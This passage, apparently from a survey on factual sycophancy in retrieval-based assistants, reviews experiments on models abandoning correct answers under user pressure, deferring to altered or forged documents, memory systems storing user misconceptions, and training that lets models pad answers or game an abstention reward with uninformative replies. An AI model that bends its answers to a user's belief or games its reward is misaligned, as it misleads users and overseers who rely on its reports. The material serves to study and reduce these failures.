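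This preference for documents is compatible with the failures on climate claims, because the experiments differed in both the user's message and the documents. In the newer study, the user who assumed that the answer was "bank" then asked an ordinary question, so the model could disagree without disobeying. The user in the climate experiment told the model what rating to give. The newer study's document line also named an answer, while most of the climate evidence needed interpretation. A model may well favor a document that states an answer over a user who mentions another, yet give in to a user who demands a particular reply when the document needs interpretation.

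Li and colleagues also tried to train models to be more discerning. They fine-tuned two small models in two ways, on questions alone and on a mixture of all 13 versions. The table shows the results averaged over users and documents. Its last column gives correction selectivity (wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost).

| Model and training | Right answers kept against a wrong assertion | Wrong answers corrected after a right assertion | Selectivity (points) |
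|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 18% | 92% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions alone | 31% | 88% | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 67% | 65% | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 25% | 86% | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions alone | 38% | 79% | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixture | 59% | 65% | 24 |

Training on the mixture at least doubled the models' selectivity, so they did not just become less likely to change their answers. But they also rejected many useful corrections that they would have accepted before. When Qwen3-8B was wrong, it accepted 92% of correct assertions before training and 65% after.

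The training may not suit retrieval either. As in SycoBench-600, the assertions came without evidence, so training on them rewards the model for relying on its memory. An assistant that answers questions about company policy needs to rely on documents for matters its memory doesn't cover, and the training mixture contained no examples of this.

### When the user supplies a passage

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about which source models favour. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, they gave six models two passages that answered the same question differently. They started with Wikipedia passages, replaced the right answer with a wrong name, date, number or place, and had a language model reword the result. One passage appeared under a label for database results, and the other was part of the user's message.

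The models made more errors when the user supplied the false passage than when the database did, up to three times as many. The researchers call this authority bias. It was strongest when the false answer was a plausible one of the same type as the correct answer, such as another person's name, and weaker when the type was different, such as a day of the week in place of a means of transport. The six models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now very old, but a further test on Llama 3 8B found the same bias.

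Authority bias differs slightly from factual sycophancy. The user stated no belief, and the model's mistake was to favor the user's passage over an equally good one from the database. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the user asked the model to "read the following paragraphs" before answering but made no such request about the database passage. The order of the passages made little difference.

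The two studies led by Li therefore don't show a fixed ranking of users and documents. In one, the user added a short opinion, and in the other, a whole passage with a request to read it. The 2026 study also found that the preference for documents almost vanished when the assertions fitted the context of the question. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models ranked sources by credibility in a consistent order, but repeating a piece of information could overturn the ranking. Three outdated copies of the travel policy might then outweigh one current copy. In more recent tests, covered in a later section, models side with credible sources over users.

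The authority-bias study also found that the models' weak step was choosing which passage to trust. The researchers asked five of the models to choose the more trustworthy passage before answering. When told which passage came from the user and which from the database, the models chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time, close to chance. When given only the correct passage, they answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly, so they could read the passages well enough.

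Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B reduced the bias for the easier substitutions but not enough for the plausible ones. The researchers' fact-checking system worked better. It finds the sentences in which the two passages contradict each other, breaks them into single facts, checks these with a web search, and indicates to the model which passage is more credible. This can settle a dispute about a public fact, but a dispute about the hotel limit would need a different check, such as the date of each policy document or the finance department's records.

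### When the document is false

Deferring to documents is useful only if the documents are sound. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. Seven models answered from memory, then with the relevant laws, then with altered versions of those laws. The researchers changed dates, jurisdictions, exceptions or the relation between provisions so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

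| Model | No law supplied | Correct law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The models that scored highest with the correct law tended to score lowest with the altered law. The gap between the two scores was 79 points for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 36 for Llama-3.1 8B. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority and hypothesise that reasoning models are more inclined to rationalise what they read. A simpler explanation is that stronger models read better. An alteration that takes several steps to follow will mislead only a model that can follow it, so Llama-3.1 8B may have resisted partly because it read poorly.

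The paper presents law as more vulnerable than medicine, but its figures support this only for some models. With altered medical passages, GPT-OSS 120B still answered 54.8% of questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 86.9% with no passage to 18.8% with an altered one, nearly as low as in law. The four smallest models scored between 11% and 19%, lower than in law.

Molfetta and colleagues call this behaviour citation sycophancy, but it is not sycophancy in the sense used here because no user expressed a belief. The finding still matters for disputes with users because a user can also supply a document, such as a memo that raises the hotel limit. An assistant that reads better will be more easily persuaded by a forged memo, unless something other than the text shows where the memo came from.

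### The figure and the objection

An employee's objection can combine a statement that the assistant is wrong, an alternative figure, a claim to special knowledge and a request. Two experiments from October 2026 examined the parts of such messages separately. Both tested models with publicly released weights on short factual questions, and neither put a document in the first prompt.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked a model a question, recorded its answer, and then varied only the user's second message. The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-7B, which first answered 119 of the 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

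| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Gives the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |

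Tran concludes that the model changes its answer in response to the answer in the user's message, not to the objection itself. This holds for correcting errors, where an objection alone fixed 12 wrong answers and naming the right answer without objecting fixed 57. The pattern recurred with other models, other question sets, and 27 everyday rewordings of the messages.

An objection with no alternative overturned 60% of the right answers, almost as many as a plainly stated wrong answer, which overturned 65%. An assistant that has correctly answered $180 could therefore abandon that figure when the employee says only "I think that's wrong". Because the employee hasn't suggested another figure, a count of errors that match the user's stated belief would miss the new answer. An objection combined with a wrong answer overturned far fewer right answers than the wrong answer alone, and the experiment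 doesn't explain why.

Tran then tested retrieval on questions that four models had answered wrongly twice. The user's next message included one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. A sentence that contained the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of the errors, depending on the model. The best-ranked sentence without the answer repaired at most 12%, or 16% when language models graded the replies. On questions that the models had answered correctly twice, that kind of sentence lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A relevant sentence that lacks the answer can thus lead a model to abandon a correct answer, much as an empty objection can.

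This is some reason for optimism about the employee's assistant. If the travel policy stays in the prompt, the $180 figure can still influence the answer, alongside whatever the employee says. But Tran's models had no such document when the user objected, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The follow-up messages mostly asked for brief answers, which left the models little room to reconsider step by step.

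### The speaker and the wording

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) kept the suggested answer fixed and varied how the user presented it. They asked 14 models 42,608 questions with 21 framings, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Averaged over topics, the models abandoned 19.5% of their right answers when the user was wrong and corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user was right.

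A user's claim to expertise made almost no difference. Accuracy differed by no more than two points between "I am an expert in this area" and "I am not an expert in this area." Telling the model that the user would evaluate its response, or asking it not to let the user down, had similarly little effect. How certain the user sounded mattered more, and a user who was "not very sure" had the least influence of all, whether right or wrong. Attributing the answer to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points when the answer was wrong, while attributing it to ChatGPT had less effect.

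These results fit the climate experiment better than they first appear to, because the user who appealed to authority there cited other researchers, which is closer to citing an outside expert than to claiming personal expertise. Yet a drop of 16 points is far smaller than Mistral-7B's fall from 52.9% to 4.3%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but the difference is what one would expect if the instruction to rate "accordingly" caused much of Mistral-7B's fall.

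The framing with the largest effect, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", raises the same suspicion. When X was a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29 points to 28%. Seo and colleagues describe this as an effect of unity between user and model, but they acknowledge that the wording may change the task. The user has already said what "we" think, so a model that repeats X may be reading the question correctly. A framing that kept "we think" but asked what "you" think was a better test of unity, and it had a smaller effect.

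Larger models were less likely to abandon right answers, with most of the improvement between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. When the user was wrong, models gave up 25.6% of their right answers about sports, compared with 12.9% in history. Questions about people, the arts and sports were harder on average, but the difference between topics remained among questions of equal difficulty. Seo and colleagues infer that models hold facts about particular people and works less firmly. A company's hotel limit is a more extreme case, because the model doesn't hold that fact at all.

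### Turning the claim into a question

If a user's assertion can distort an answer, removing the assertion might help. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten assertions that varied in how certain they were, whether they affirmed or denied the point, and whose view they expressed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement.

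Questions scored near zero, and assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores were higher for beliefs than for plain statements, and highest for convictions. They were also somewhat higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn each assertion into a question before answering. The effects below are on the scale of their statistical model, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

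| Treatment of the user's assertion | Estimated level of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answer it directly | 1.13 |
| Answer it with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrite it as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| Have a separate model rewrite it, then answer only the question | −0.55 |

The separate model probably worked best because the answering model never received the original assertion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than simply instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

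None of this measures factual sycophancy directly, since the questions had no clear right answers. The scoring also favours questions because a reply can't agree excessively with a view nobody has stated, so some of the difference follows from the definition. Two of the three tested models served as judges, and Sonnet 4.5 gave consistently higher scores than GPT-5, although the researchers' analysis allowed for this.

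Rewriting the user's claim as a question is still worth testing on an assistant that answers from documents, and the form of the question would matter. "I'm sure the limit is $250" could become "Is the limit $250?", the kind of yes/no question Dubois and colleagues used. This removes the employee's certainty but keeps the figure, and in Tran's experiment a plainly stated figure was enough to displace most right answers. Asking "What is the hotel limit?" removes both. If the employee has also pasted in a memo that changes the limit, the rewritten question has to keep the memo, because it is the only part of the message that should change the answer.

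## Experiments in which the user's belief changes what is retrieved or remembered

In a working assistant, the model writes its search query after reading the user's message, so a user's mistaken belief can affect which documents come back. Experiments that keep the document fixed cannot measure this effect. If the assistant keeps notes about its users, a mistaken belief can also return from an earlier conversation. In both cases the model may report its sources faithfully and still repeat the mistake.

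### From a leading question to a cited error

Suppose the employee asks, "Which section sets the $250 hotel limit?" The model searches for "travel policy $250 hotel limit section". The company's index holds the current policy, which sets the limit at $180, and an edition from several years ago, which allows up to $250 a night. A neutral query would match both editions about equally well, and the current one would probably rank first. With "$250" in the query, the old edition ranks first and the current one ranks too low to be retrieved. The assistant replies that section 3 sets the limit at $250 and links to the old edition.

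This answer passes a source-support check, with citation recall and precision both at 100%, because the cited passage fully supports the statement. The check does not include the current policy because the search never returned it.

A model may compound a user's mistake by favoring retrieved pages that repeat it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the query and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone. A page that repeats the user's mistake is highly relevant to a query that contains it.

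Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, gave three models a live Google search and asked each 15 questions in a row on one contested topic, some supporting a claim and others challenging it. Out of 14 opportunities to change position, GPT-4o mini changed about nine times on average, Llama 4 Maverick five and Gemini 2.5 Flash two. The models read both the slanted questions and the search results, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed their positions.

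### Where a wrong guess takes effect

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, examined searching and answering separately. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Each collection contained some documents supporting the right answer and others supporting a particular wrong one. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also offered the wrong answer as a guess, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The model could then search and open documents, taking up to eight actions in total.

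The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user added the wrong guess. "Contrary evidence" means a document that supports the right answer.

| Model | Search returned contrary evidence | Model opened contrary evidence | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
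| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models erred mainly when searching. Sol never adopted the user's wrong guess in the 66 trials in which it opened contrary evidence. MiniMax M2.5 found the evidence almost as often as it did without the guess, but adopted the guess in about 45% of the trials in which it opened a contradicting document. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

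The search tool matched keywords, so it favoured documents containing the wrong name whenever a query included it. A search engine that matches meaning might return more balanced results. Luna often put the name in its queries, which may reflect a preference for confirming the guess or just a habit of copying words from the question. Xiao and Yu also caution that the effect of a user's guess could come from trust in the user as well as from sycophancy.

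### Searching for objections

One remedy for a leading query that hides contrary evidence is to search for that evidence deliberately. Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, built a system that tries to refute its own drafts. One test question asks whether doctors should use a defibrillator on a patient whose heart has flatlined. The draft gives the answer familiar from television, that a shock can restart the heart. The system then writes queries to find evidence against the draft, and a classifier estimates the probability that each retrieved passage contradicts it. If the probability for any passage reaches 0.5, the model rewrites the answer using both the original passages and the new ones. In this example, the new answer is that guidelines recommend CPR, not defibrillation.

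On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the system answered 79.8% correctly with GPT-4o. Versions of Self-RAG and CRAG, two earlier methods that check the quality of retrieved evidence, scored 71.1% and 71.4%. Ravishankara repeated the test with a collection that held more contrary evidence. The system revised 239 drafts instead of 200, but it answered only two more questions correctly, raising its accuracy to 80.05%. It got 124 questions right that Self-RAG got wrong, and 60 wrong that Self-RAG got right. Some of those 60 errors may have come from objections to drafts that were already correct.

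The paper assumes that leading questions skew retrieval but doesn't measure this. It also has no comparison with ordinary retrieval, so part of the gain may come simply from letting the model look a second time.

Xiao and Yu tried a simpler version, in which they instructed models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. Qwen3-Next opened contrary documents more often and became 23.0 points more accurate. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate but opened hardly any more contrary documents, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

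### Repetition and order

A leading query may also return several pages that make the same claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studied how models weigh such sets, using GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes/no questions with about nine web paragraphs each. No user expressed a view. In the main experiment, four models answered from memory and then read up to ten paragraphs that opposed their answer. The paragraphs either came from different sources or were GPT-4o paraphrases of a single source.

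Paraphrases overturned more answers than different sources did in all four models (69.8% against 62.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 76.5% against 67.6% for a small DeepSeek model). With only one or two paragraphs, different sources overturned more of the Llama model's answers, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of paragraphs grew. Quality may explain some of the difference, since automated graders rated three quarters of the web paragraphs as weak evidence and GPT-4o may have written more clearly. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which diverse documents greatly improved correctness, while duplicates and paraphrases did little.

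Repetition had less influence on the Llama model when the prompt already contained one paragraph for each side, though this was not always true of smaller models. The Llama result is a reason to retrieve at least one dissenting page. The Llama model was also slightly more likely (3.5%) to keep its original answer when the paragraph supporting it came first.

Order has a much larger effect when the model has to choose what to open. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results, putting the one that supported the wrong answer above the one that supported the right answer. Nine models then adopted the wrong answer 8 to 66 points more often. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at once, order detectably affected only one of the ten tested. Even Opus 5, which had resisted the user's guess, adopted the wrong answer 26 points more often when the document supporting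 it came first. It opened the document with the right answer in only 58 of those 200 trials, and it never adopted the wrong answer in those 58. An assistant can therefore resist the user's belief and still give a wrong answer because the user's wording changed the ranking.

Asking the model which source mattered helps little. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which paragraph would change its answer most if removed. It chose correctly on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine paragraphs.

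### What a memory keeps

Many assistants carry information from one conversation to the next. A typical memory system extracts short statements from a chat, stores them, and adds them to later prompts when they seem relevant. If the employee once insisted on $250, that figure can reappear when they ask a neutral question months later.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured sycophancy with a benchmark called MIST. A simulated user expresses a misconception in a chat, and the assistant then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the chat but answered with the user's wrong option after it. The table compares GPT-5.2 when it has the whole chat in its prompt with GPT-5.2 when it uses three commercial memory systems.

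| Questions | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral choices | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The paper's headline finding, that memory raises sycophancy by up to 40%, depends on the moral questions. On those, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the whole chat to 40.2% with Mem0. On the science and medicine questions, which are closer to testing factual sycophancy, GPT-5.2's rate at least doubled but rose by less than three percentage points.

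Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's statement and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate with Zep, which also stores the assistant's replies, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user then accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, because the retraction came from the user and was therefore stored. Summaries of the whole conversation produced less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length tested, so shortening the chat is not enough to cause the problem.

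The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0 and checked that it could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral choices | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract from the assistant's replies too | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
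| Store summaries instead | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Neither of the two better remedies, giving Mem0 the assistant's replies and using summaries, is ready for use. The researchers got Mem0 to process the replies by labelling them as the user's, so the memory often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. The summaries had no mechanism for reconciling new information with old.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to prefer the whole chat. On objective questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the wrong answer suggested by the user's history 18.7% of the time without access to that history, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.5% with Mem0. The two studies' results probably differ because their conversations did. The simulated users in MemSyco-Bench mentioned habits and familiar ideas in passing instead of stating obvious errors. The assistant had less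 reason to correct them, so the full transcript probably had fewer corrections to preserve.

Even accurate memories can lead an assistant to a wrong answer. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected questions for which every retrieved memory was true and relevant. Adding the memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages imply a test of only about 75 questions. In one of the paper's examples, the user is a cardiologist who prefers treatment A, but the patient's records favour treatment B. The assistant can reasonably use technical language because of the user's profession, but that doesn't justify recommending A.

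When an assistant saves notes from a chat, it can make a user's claim sound more certain than the user did. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 16 models ran as personal agents that could save anything from one chat and read it in the next. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the user's claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, giving it more authority than the user had. Answers in the next chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. Agents are more likely to save claims they already accept, so saving may not have caused the whole difference. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, reliance on them fell from 35.3% to 29.3% in one of the two agent frameworks.

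In the same framework, the newer GPT-6 Sol relied on users' claims in 15.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.5. Most of the claims were opinions or social judgements, so the figures are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave if it could look up the answer.

### After the user takes it back

An employee who realises the mistake may write, "Sorry, ignore what I said about $250," but the false figure is still in the prompt. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether such a retraction restores the answer the model would have given without the false claim. A user pushed a wrong answer over several turns, then one of several repairs followed. Seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, giving 14 model-benchmark pairings. A pairing counted as recovered only if its accuracy and answer probabilities returned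 almost exactly to their original levels.

| Repair | Pairings recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Developer deletes the conversation | 14 of 14 |

Some recoveries were large but fell short of the strict standard. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9.6% before any pressure, 92.6% under pressure and 10.7% after the user asked it to ignore the claim. For Mistral-7B on the other benchmark, the same request lowered the probability only from 91.5% to 75.0%, compared with 9.1% before any pressure. Deleting the conversation works almost by definition, since nothing is left to influence the model. The transcripts also contained the model's own replies under pressure, so some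 of the lasting effect may come from the model staying consistent with what it had already said.

When Shnaidman left the conversation in place and added a trusted passage, accuracy averaged 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the claim. This is a best case, because the passage came from the benchmark's answer key. The travel policy could serve as the trusted passage in the employee's case, as long as the search for it no longer includes "$250".

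### Deciding which part is at fault

The answer that cited the old policy doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it is reasonable to call it factual sycophancy in the assistant as a whole, because the employee's belief changed the answer without adding any evidence. The sycophancy was in the query and not in the final answer, where the model followed the evidence it had, which gave the figure as $250. The answer wasn't a hallucination, because that figure appeared in both a document and the employee's message. If a neutral query would also have returned the old edition, the mistake is an ordinary retrieval error.

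A developer can measure how much a user's false belief affects the search and the answering step by varying the query and the message separately. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 answers match the belief when the query and message are both neutral, 90 when only the query contains the belief, and 60 when only the message does. The belief therefore adds 8 percentage points through the search and 5 through the answering step. A test with fixed documents would detect only the 5-point increase from the answering step.

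Experiments on memory need a similar comparison and a check of what the system stored. If the stored note is "The user thinks the limit is $250" and the assistant confirms that figure even though the current policy is in its prompt, the error comes from the answering model. If the note is "The hotel limit is $250", the extraction step has already recorded a belief as a fact, and a model that receives no other source is unlikely to detect the error.

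Xiang and colleagues tested conflicts between a user's memory and objective evidence by running the small model Qwen3-8B with several memory systems. One system, LightMem, returned only the misleading memory in 89% of cases, and the model got none of those right. Another, A-Mem, returned both the memory and the evidence every time, but the model was right in only 26% of cases. Ning and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with A-Mem on the same task, and it answered every question correctly. A developer could therefore fix the failures with A-Mem by using a better model, but would first have to get LightMem to retrieve the evidence.

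## Training experiments against fabrication and against agreement

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes how a model responds to what it reads, whereas better search and cleaner memories change what it reads. Researchers have used fine-tuning to reduce both fabrication and agreement, but mostly in separate experiments, so they know much less about how training against one affects the other.

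### Preferring supported claims

A developer who wants to train a model to make up fewer facts first needs a quick way to score its answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an estimate that professionals need about nine minutes to check one generated biography. They automated the scoring in two ways. In one, GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The other, which used no outside text, turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", asked a model 20 times, and took the share of replies giving the most common answer as a measure of confidence.

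The researchers then sampled ten biographies of each person and paired them up, with the higher-scoring biography in each pair marked as the better one. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. If π₀ is the probability of an answer before training and π its probability now, DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

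where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket starts at zero and grows as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, which lowers the loss.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model against fabrication cut the rate of factual errors by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions, compared with the standard chat version of Llama 2. Only training on the Wikipedia scores both increased correct statements and reduced incorrect ones. Training on confidence scores came close, but a model that makes the same mistake 20 times gets the highest confidence score.

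### Teaching new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a reason for a company not to replace retrieval with fine-tuning on questions and answers about its travel policy. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S many factual questions, repeating each one, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

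The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at answering questions about facts it already had. A regression gave

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. Suppose half the examples are unknown. A model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones scores about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it scores about 36.4%.

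Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown to the model. When training stopped at the best point, the model correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it knew most reliably. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered only 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues treat this loss of accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. They think it happens because the examples train the model to produce answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

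Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that training on well-known facts improved factuality, while training on poorly known ones made models miss questions they could otherwise answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly taught answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model taught that the hotel limit is $180 might then also give $180 as the meal allowance. Putting the policy in the prompt of each training example should prevent much of this, because the model can then learn to read the figure instead of recalling it.

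### Rewards checked against retrieved text

DPO usually learns from answers collected before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, so it can penalise mistakes that the original model did not make. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real chatbot requests that called for factual answers.

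For each request, they stored up to ten web pages. The model wrote its answers without seeing these pages, and a larger model compared each answer with the most relevant passages. An answer earned 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The all-or-nothing reward discourages padding. Suppose nine of an answer's ten claims are true. If the reward is the share of true claims, the answer scores 0.9, and adding ten true but trivial claims raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the error. Under the all-or-nothing reward, neither version gets a reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes the same padding when the reward penalises the proportion of false claims, and gives low-value claims less weight to counter it.

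The table compares several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Imitating the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
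| DPO on factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The AI judge's reward for general quality increased false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The reward for the share of supported claims greatly reduced errors but also made answers vaguer and less useful. The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors further with little loss on AlpacaEval, and the model's average score on ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 before training to 62.2.

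The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were therefore false.

On short questions, the model mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". PopQA asks about little-known people and works, and GPQA asks difficult science questions. The table combines the published error rates with the accuracy on attempted questions.

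| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The model also stopped giving some correct answers, but it had not lost the knowledge. When instructed to give a best guess, it was slightly more accurate than before training.

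The model still answers some questions, even though an abstention always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it is right, because training penalises it for moving away from the starting model. In the formula from the section on formal arguments, training multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose the starting model gets a question right 40% of the time, gets it wrong 50% and abstains 10%. Strong optimisation removes the wrong answers and leaves 80% right answers and 20% abstentions. If the starting model is never right but abstains 5% of the time, the trained model abstains almost always. The model therefore learns to abstain selectively, although the reward includes no measure of confidence.

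The balance is easily upset, because a right answer earns no more reward than an abstention. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty too much, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers.

The experiment also differs from grounded answering in two ways. The checker looked for contradictions with the retrieved passages, not support in them, so an invented hotel limit of $200 would earn full reward if no passage gave a limit. And the model answered from memory, so the results show that retrieved text can help train it, but not that the training improves how it reads a document in the prompt.

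### Rewards for abstaining

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to models that search. Its method first estimates the probability p that a model trained without abstention will answer each question correctly. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining roughly 1 − p. Abstaining therefore earns more on average when p is below about 0.5, the same threshold as a confidence target of t = 0.5 in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. At p = 0.3, for example, abstaining earns about 0.7, while attempting an answer earns 0.3 on average. The full method also scales p and adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.

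*GRACE* (2026) trains models to judge whether the supplied text is sufficient. A model that answers from the evidence when it shouldn't, or doesn't when it should, earns only a reward for correct formatting. If it rightly answers from the evidence, it also earns rewards for the passage it quotes and the answer it gives, each scored by how many words it shares, in order, with a reference. An answer can therefore score well despite getting a crucial word wrong. For example, "The hotel limit is $250 a night" matches six of the seven words in the reference "The hotel limit is $180 a night".

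### Making the user's opinion uninformative

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed training data for handling users who hold mistaken beliefs, which none of these rewards targets. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, so the model had to learn to ignore the professor's view.

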